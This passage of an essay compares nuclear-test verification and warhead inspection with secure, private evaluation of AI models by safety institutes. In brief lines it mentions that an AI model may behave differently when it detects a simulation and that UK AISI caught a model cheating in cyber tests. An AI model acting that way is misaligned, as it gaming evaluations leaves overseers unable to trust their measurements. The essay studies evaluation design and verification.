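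Yeaw believes that China used decoupling, the method that Bethe and Latter described in 1959. If so, analysts can infer very little about the yield from the magnitude. The Semipalatinsk formula, applied well below its normal range, gives about five tonnes for an explosion packed tightly in rock. If a cavity weakened the signal by the full factor of 300, the same magnitude would correspond to about 11 kilotons. To choose between these estimates, an analyst would need to know whether China had dug such a cavity, and that evidence would come from satellites, informants and intercepted messages.

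Intelligence agencies also make claims that the public system cannot test. NIPP (2025), an American defence think tank, quotes a 2020 State Department finding that Russia had carried out experiments that released nuclear energy. In the same finding, the department admitted that the United States did not know how many, if any, of the previous year's experiments had involved a self-sustaining nuclear reaction. Readers have to trust the agencies on such claims, as they did before VELA. Governments are trying to detect smaller nuclear explosions. *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that NNSA set off an underground chemical explosion for this purpose in September 2026.

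### How much of this AI institutes could copy

The seismologists had some advantages that no policy can give an AI institute. The rock under Kazakhstan was the same in 1988 as in 1976, so once they had the right correction, they could apply it to every old recording, but a proxy test's error rate may change with every generation of models. Seismic signals also crossed borders without anyone's permission, whereas a company can refuse to let an institute test its model. And the Soviet Union eventually published the true yields, but nobody will ever publish a list of the models that would have helped someone make a nerve agent.

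A bomb's makers can hide the explosion in a cavity, but the bomb itself doesn't respond to being measured. UK AISI, by contrast, has to worry that an AI model may itself behave differently in a simulation.

Open-weight models are the closest equivalent to the microfilmed recordings, because a downloaded copy stays the same and a sceptical researcher can repeat a published test on it years later. The most capable models are mostly closed, but people could learn how to test models by practising on open ones, much as seismologists learned by studying earthquakes.

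Steady public funding would help AI safety institutes as it helped seismologists. VELA spent roughly $20 million a year on seismology in the 1960s, twice CAISI's present budget before adjusting for inflation. In the 1990s, an Air Force programme for university seismology had budget trouble every year, and many leading researchers chose not to take part, according to the National Research Council. Unreliable funding would probably deter AI researchers more, because they have much better-paid alternatives than seismologists did. The seismologists' record also suggests that researchers can accept defence funding and still contradict their funder. The Pentagon paid for much of the research that discredited its own yield estimates, and it could not easily suppress the results because the recordings were public.

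AI safety institutes can only partly adopt seismologists' practice of sharing data openly, because seismic records never helped anyone build a bomb, while AI test questions about the hard steps of a weapons project might. Openness can also endanger the people who practise it. Youlin Chen, an American seismologist who has studied underground nuclear tests, has been detained in China since November 2024 on spying charges, according to his supporters and a US senator quoted in *US expert on underground nuclear tests held in China for 18 months* (Valerio and McCarthy, 2026).

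Joint calibration is the condition that AI institutes most need to copy. Combining independent methods reduces random error. Van der Vink and Paine calculate that two methods, each accurate to a factor of two, give a combined factor of 1.6, and three give 1.5. But more stations would not have revealed the bias if analysts had put every reading through the Nevada formula. Similarly, adding questions to an AI test cannot reveal that the test is a poor proxy for the capability it is meant to measure.

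The AI equivalent of the 1988 experiment would be to run CAISI's open tests and the NSA's classified benchmark on the same models and compare the results. The two agencies should agree beforehand to publish how far the results differed, because in 1988 the US government withheld the Soviet yields and outsiders had to wait for Moscow to release them.

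## Warhead inspection: checking a secret object without learning the secret

Seismologists could measure a Soviet bomb from another continent because its explosion shook the ground there. A stored warhead sends out no such signal, so an inspector has to stand next to it with a radiation detector, and the readings would reveal its design. The Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids the nuclear powers from helping other countries make nuclear weapons, so they cannot show those readings to the IAEA's international staff. The inspector therefore has to check the object without learning how it works.

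A civilian AI institute can be in the same position as a warhead inspector if a company will not let it see inside a model, or a weapons laboratory will not show it the test questions. Physicists have worked on the problem of inspecting warheads this way for about three decades.

### The Trilateral Initiative

In 1996 the United States, Russia and the IAEA began designing a system for checking plutonium and enriched uranium from dismantled weapons. The two countries wanted the IAEA to check the components while their properties were still secret, because first converting the material into a form that revealed no secrets might have taken decades.

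In *The Trilateral Initiative*, Shea, who headed the IAEA's office for the project, lists four levels of ambition. Inspectors could accept only material with no secrets in it, accept secret items without trying to establish that they were warheads or warhead parts, confirm that the items were warheads or warhead parts, or follow each warhead from the moment it left its missile. The parties chose the second, so they gave up at the start on establishing whether a container really held a warhead, which is what most outsiders would want to know.

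They also needed to know how many containers to check. They worked on the assumption that a country could change the strategic balance by secretly withdrawing about 1% of the material. If a country emptied ten of the 1,000 containers it submitted, inspectors would have to check about 260 at random to have a 95% chance of finding at least one empty one. This assumes their instrument always gives the right answer.

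The instrument was the hard part. Shea explained in *Report on the Trilateral Initiative* (2001) that the experts considered every possible measurement method and concluded that each could reveal weapon secrets to anyone who saw the raw data. They therefore decided that the instrument would collect all the data but show the inspector almost none of it.

### How an information barrier works

An information barrier is a device or procedure that measures a secret object and reveals only an agreed result. For plutonium it works roughly like this:

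1. The owner puts the item, in a sealed container, into a shielded enclosure with the detectors and closes the door.
2. The detectors record gamma rays, whose energies show which isotopes (variants) of plutonium are present, and neutrons, which help to show how much plutonium there is.
3. A computer inside the enclosure compares the results with thresholds that both sides have agreed on and that are not secret.
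4. For each threshold, a final component lets through a single yes or no, which turns on a green or a red light outside.

The properties that the lights indicate are called attributes. A Russian weapons laboratory at Sarov built a machine of this kind, the AVNG, to check whether a container holds plutonium, whether there is more than 2 kg of it, and whether it has less than a tenth as much plutonium-240 as plutonium-239, as weapons material does.

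The machine can instead compare the item with a template, which is a stored measurement of a reference item. Glaser, Barak and colleagues note in *Physical Public Templates for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (2020) that one American system recognises warheads from only 16 numbers, each a count of gamma rays in one energy band. Its predecessor has confirmed the identity of plutonium components at the Pantex weapons plant since 1994.

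A template catches cheating that attributes miss. Suppose the owner removes 1.5 kg of plutonium from a 4 kg component before the inspection. The remaining 2.5 kg still turns all three lights green, but it would not match a template made from the complete component. However, the template is itself secret, and the inspector needs some reason to believe that it came from a real weapon.

### A device that both sides have to trust

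The owner has to be certain that the machine reveals no secrets (certification), and the inspector has to be certain that its results are correct (authentication). *The Attribute Measurement Technique*, by MacArthur, Langner and colleagues, points out that either would be easy alone, since a locked box with no display would satisfy the owner and a full readout would satisfy the inspector. It acknowledges that red and green lights inspire only a little more confidence than the locked box, because lights that cannot show a secret also give little evidence. From outside, a working machine would look the same as a box containing only a battery and three green bulbs.

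The two sides can design the machine together, but one has to handle it last before the measurement, and the other may suspect tampering. Under the Trilateral Initiative, the country that owned the plutonium would also have manufactured the machine. In 2001, Shea called authentication the IAEA's most challenging task.

The engineers' best solution was to give the machine two modes. In the open mode it measures plutonium whose properties are not secret and displays all its data, so the inspector can check that the lights are right. In the secure mode it shows only the lights. The open-mode check gives the inspector reason to trust the secure mode only if the machine measures the same way in both. The Sarov engineers therefore gave the AVNG two computers. One controls the doors and the display and receives the mode setting. The other does the measuring and receives no information from the first,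 so it cannot change how it measures according to the mode.

They demonstrated the machine to American observers over three days in June 2009. The observers sat in a conference room elsewhere on the site and watched the measurements later on video. To make sure that the film was genuine, they handed over unpredictable objects each morning, such as an airline baggage tag, and looked for them in that day's recording. They also telephoned the operators and asked them to smile and wave at the camera. They chose one of the plutonium samples themselves. The thresholds determine which lights should have come on:

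| Item | Contains plutonium | Less than a tenth plutonium-240 | More than 2 kg |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 kg of plutonium, ratio 0.07 | green | green | green |
| 1 kg, ratio 0.07 | green | green | red |
| 1 kg, ratio 0.25 | green | red | red |
| imitation without plutonium | red | – | – |

Kondratov, Livke and colleagues report in *AVNG System Demonstration* that the lights were correct every time. The machine also shut itself down when the operators opened a door during a secure measurement or cut the power.

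The evidence for the secure mode was thin, however, because the operators used it for only one assay, of the 1 kg sample with the ratio of 0.25, after disguising the container as a secret one. They had also made a 2 kg sample with a ratio of 0.10, exactly on both thresholds, where mistakes are most likely, but apparently did not measure it in the demonstration. Thron, MacArthur and colleagues conclude in *AVNG Authentication Features* that authentication generally gives no absolute confidence and consists of many partial reasons for trust.

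By then the initiative was long over. In 2002 its working group reported that no technical problem would prevent the IAEA from doing the job, and a model agreement was almost ready. But the new administrations in Washington and Moscow were less interested in it than their predecessors, and a separate plutonium agreement between the two countries had drawn attention away. They declared the project a success and left it to each country to sign an agreement with the IAEA. Years later neither had signed one, and Shea was still urging them to do so.

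### Norway inspects a warhead that does not exist

Both governments in the Trilateral Initiative already knew how to build nuclear weapons. Most countries don't, and they will also want to know whether disarmament is real. According to Hoibraten (2011), Britain and Norway began working together in 2007 on how to verify that a warhead has been dismantled, the first such collaboration between a state with nuclear weapons and one without them. They started with the task they considered easiest, following one warhead out of many through dismantlement.

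Britain and Norway practised with an imaginary warhead and, at first, with their roles reversed. Norway played a nuclear power called Torland, and Britain played Luvania, a country without nuclear weapons. This protected real warhead secrets, because the Norwegian hosts had none to give away. The teams were testing managed access, in which a host lets inspectors into a sensitive site under restrictions. In December 2008 they negotiated what the inspectors would be allowed to see and visited the buildings, and in June 2009 the inspectors monitored the pretend dismantlement. In 2010 Britain hosted an exercise on how a host's security measures affect an inspection (UK-Norway Initiative, 2012).

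The two countries also developed an information barrier together. Mykkeltveit (2012) describes the goal as a robust, simple and fairly cheap device that identifies radioactive sources in sealed containers. Simplicity helps both sides, because a device with fewer parts has fewer places to hide a way of leaking secrets or faking results. Once the device has confirmed that a container holds the declared item, the inspectors still have to keep track of that container through every room and overnight stop, using seals and other records. If they lose track of it for an hour, they may have to start again.

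*The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015) lists confidence in the verification process as a research area separate from managed access and information barriers. In an exercise that Britain ran with the United States in 2010 and 2011, participants played hosts and inspectors. The Federation of American Scientists' *Human Factors in Verifying Warhead Dismantlement* reports that the exercise showed the confidence between them "could be easily disrupted", which suggests why confidence deserves separate research.

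Neither the British nor the Norwegian team had to find out whether the host was hiding other warheads elsewhere. An information barrier can only check objects that the owner presents for inspection.

### Counting to 5,000

An information barrier hides secret data after recording it. Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a way to avoid recording the secret at all in *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (*Nature*, 2014). In cryptography, a zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

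*A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (Glaser and Goldston, 2015) introduces the idea with two cups of marbles. The owner wants to prove that both cups hold the same number of marbles without revealing the number. She prepares two bags, each with exactly enough marbles to bring a cup up to an agreed total. The inspector decides which bag goes into which cup and then counts. If both cups reach the total whichever way he assigns the bags, they started out equal, and the count has shown him only the total, which he already knew.

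In a warhead inspection, bubbles take the place of the marbles. The inspector fires a beam of neutrons at the warhead, and detectors on the far side record how many get through. Each detector is a small tube in which a neutron can create a visible bubble, so it has no electronics that either side could tamper with. Before the inspection, the owner secretly puts enough bubbles into each detector that a genuine warhead would bring its total to about 5,000.

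Suppose a genuine warhead adds 1,800 bubbles at one position, and the owner preloads that detector with 3,200. The total should be about 5,000, but because neutrons arrive at random, it typically varies by about the square root of that number, or 71. If a fake lets more neutrons through and adds 2,050 bubbles, the total comes to 5,250. The excess of 250 is about 3.5 times the typical variation, and chance alone produces a deviation that large in either direction only about once in 2,500 counts.

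A dishonest owner could try to hide the fake by preloading its detector with only 2,950. To prevent this, the owner has to offer the detectors in pairs, and the inspector chooses which one to use on the reference warhead and which on the item under inspection:

| | As the cheat hopes | The other way round |
|---|---|---|
| Reference warhead | 3,200 + 1,800 = 5,000 | 2,950 + 1,800 = 4,750 |
| Fake | 2,950 + 2,050 = 5,000 | 3,200 + 2,050 = 5,250 |

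The cheat succeeds half the time in one round, but only once in 32 times over five rounds.

Even the random variation could leak information. If the owner preloaded exactly 3,200 bubbles every time, only the 1,800 from the beam would vary, by about 42. An inspector who saw many counts vary by 42 instead of 71 could work out the secret number. The preload therefore has to vary at random too. The total then varies by about 71 however the 5,000 divides between the preload and the beam, so a match reveals nothing about the secret number.

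A single odd count does not show that a warhead is fake. In *Toward a Secure Inspection System for Nuclear Warhead Verification Without Information Barrier*, Glaser, Barak and Goldston describe an array of 367 detectors. With that many, about one genuine warhead in seven would produce at least one deviation of 250 by chance, so the inspector has to look at all the counts together. In their simulations, which used a lower total of 1,000 bubbles, they replaced the tungsten rings of a harmless test object with lead ones. When the test was set to wrongly flag 5% of genuine objects, it missed fewer than 1% of the fakes with 60 to 65 detectors. Inspectors would test flagged items again.

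They later simulated the removal of 543 grams of tungsten, 7% of the total. They also proposed a second beam of slower neutrons for plutonium, because fast neutrons do not distinguish isotopes well. Princeton researchers have since compared real objects without revealing sensitive information about them, according to Cosmos' *Fake nuclear warheads exposed with neutron imaging*.

### Identical, but identical to what?

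In September 2014 a panel at Sandia, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, reviewed the proposal. The panel liked the inspector's last-minute choice, which gives an outsider real influence over a measurement the owner otherwise controls. But the method only proves that objects match each other. Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues (2015) warn in *Report on a Zero-Knowledge Protocol Tabletop Exercise* that all the items a country declares could match and still be empty containers.

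The inspector therefore needs one warhead that he already trusts. Glaser and colleagues suggest picking it at random from a deployed missile, reasonably assuming that a country would not put dummy warheads on missiles it relies on. A suspicious rival might object that the country had installed a dummy there years earlier to fool the inspector. The Sandia panel suggests choosing several warheads across a missile field and checking that they match, so that a cheating country would have to install many dummies. Even then, the inspector's trust depends on knowledge of how armies behave, which he cannot get from physics measurements.

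The method also protects the owner only when everything goes right. If someone forgot to turn on the neutron beam, the detectors would show the preload alone, and the inspector could work out how the warhead absorbs neutrons. A slight misalignment would show up as edges in the image. The owner could shuffle the detectors before showing them, so that the inspector could not tell which position each count came from. Alternatively, the owner could check the results before the inspector sees them, but could then also alter them. Glaser and Goldston propose photographing the detectors before this check and leaving the film undeveloped, so that the inspector can later compare the photograph with the detectors.

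Cryptographers also want a zero-knowledge proof to convince only the person who takes part in it. Nobody else can rely on a transcript, because it could be forged. Marleau and colleagues observe that this is a disadvantage in arms control, because other countries want confirmation that the owner and the inspector did not stage the result. An AI institute also needs to be able to show outsiders that its results were not staged.

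### Secret questions and a private model

When an outside body tests a company's model, the company usually wants to stop anyone from copying the model's weights, and the evaluator usually wants to stop the company from seeing its questions and training on them. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) finds that existing and proposed methods for secure testing rarely consider the evaluator's need for privacy.

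The closest AI equivalent of an information barrier is a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer whose contents stay hidden even from the people who run the machine. The company sends in its model in encrypted form, and the evaluator sends in the questions. The hardware produces a signed statement of which program it is running, which both sides can check before they release their secrets. The enclave runs the model on the questions and outputs only what both sides have agreed on, which may be just a score.

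OpenMined, a non-profit that writes privacy software, tried this with staff from UK AISI and Anthropic before the institute was renamed. OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* describes a small test on an Nvidia H100 chip, in which an open-source model, standing in for Anthropic's own, answered biology questions hosted by the institute. The pilot showed that the mechanism could work, but it did not require Anthropic to trust the enclave with Claude.

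In August 2026 Google DeepMind (2026) announced a test of its proprietary model Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. AVERI, a non-profit focused on auditing AI companies, tested it with unreleased questions from the industry consortium MLCommons, and Singapore's AI safety institute then tested it with its own. Neither evaluator could see the model's weights, and Google DeepMind could see neither the questions nor the answers, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. OpenMined's claim that nobody had done this before is plausible. However, the model was one of Google's lighter ones and more than a year old, so the company risked less than it would have with its newest model.

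The enclaves were in Google's own cloud, which resembles the rule that the owner of the plutonium manufactures the instrument. Google DeepMind says that cryptographic checks confirm that the questions stayed private. Such checks let an evaluator verify more than a green light does. The evaluator still has to trust the chip and whoever vouches for its signature, and few institutes could take such a chip apart to look for a hidden flaw. Shared standards would help, and NIST is working with OpenMined on private evaluations to inform them.

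### What the enclave cannot vouch for

For the most sensitive tests, an enclave could let a weapons laboratory write the questions and a civilian institute supervise the test. The company would learn nothing about the questions, and the institute would receive only a pass or a fail, much as Anthropic receives only general results from NNSA. The institute could confirm that the laboratory had tested the right model with the right program, and that nobody had altered the score.

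The enclave could not confirm that the questions were any good. If the laboratory had written them about a step that attackers find easy, the enclave would still run them as written and report a pass. The signed statement covers only the program and the data, not how real weapons projects fail. Similarly, the lights at Sarov could confirm the presence of more than 2 kg of plutonium, but not that anyone had built a bomb with it.

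Secrecy also removes some of the usual ways to find mistakes. UK AISI caught a model cheating in its cyber tests, but a tester who receives only a score could not do that, or tell whether a model lacked the knowledge or refused to answer. Someone with clearance would have to read the transcripts inside the secure site.

The zero-knowledge method does not solve this either. It works because both sides know in advance that an honest count is 5,000, so the result reveals nothing new. Nobody knows in advance what a new model will score, and the score is useful only because the institute learns something from it.

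Template matching, by contrast, is easier for AI than for warheads. A digital fingerprint can be calculated from a model's weights, and two copies with the same fingerprint are, for all practical purposes, identical. An institute could use this to check that the model it tested in June is the one the company has installed in July, if it can inspect the installed copy. If it can't, it could borrow the idea of taking the reference warhead from a deployed missile. It could put a few hundred harmless questions to the public service and to the copy in the enclave, and check whether the answers differ more than chance would explain. This comparison could miss small changes to the model.

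The institute can also check whether a secret test responds to anything. The Trilateral partners planned to give the IAEA plutonium samples that would pass and fail each attribute, and the Sandia panel suggested letting inspectors bring an object that ought to fail. An AI institute could submit an open model with extensive knowledge of chemistry and a version from which researchers had removed much of that knowledge. If both got the same score, something would be wrong with the test. If the second scored lower, the institute would know that the test measures some knowledge of chemistry, but would still need someone with access to the real task to say whether that knowledge matters for a weapon.
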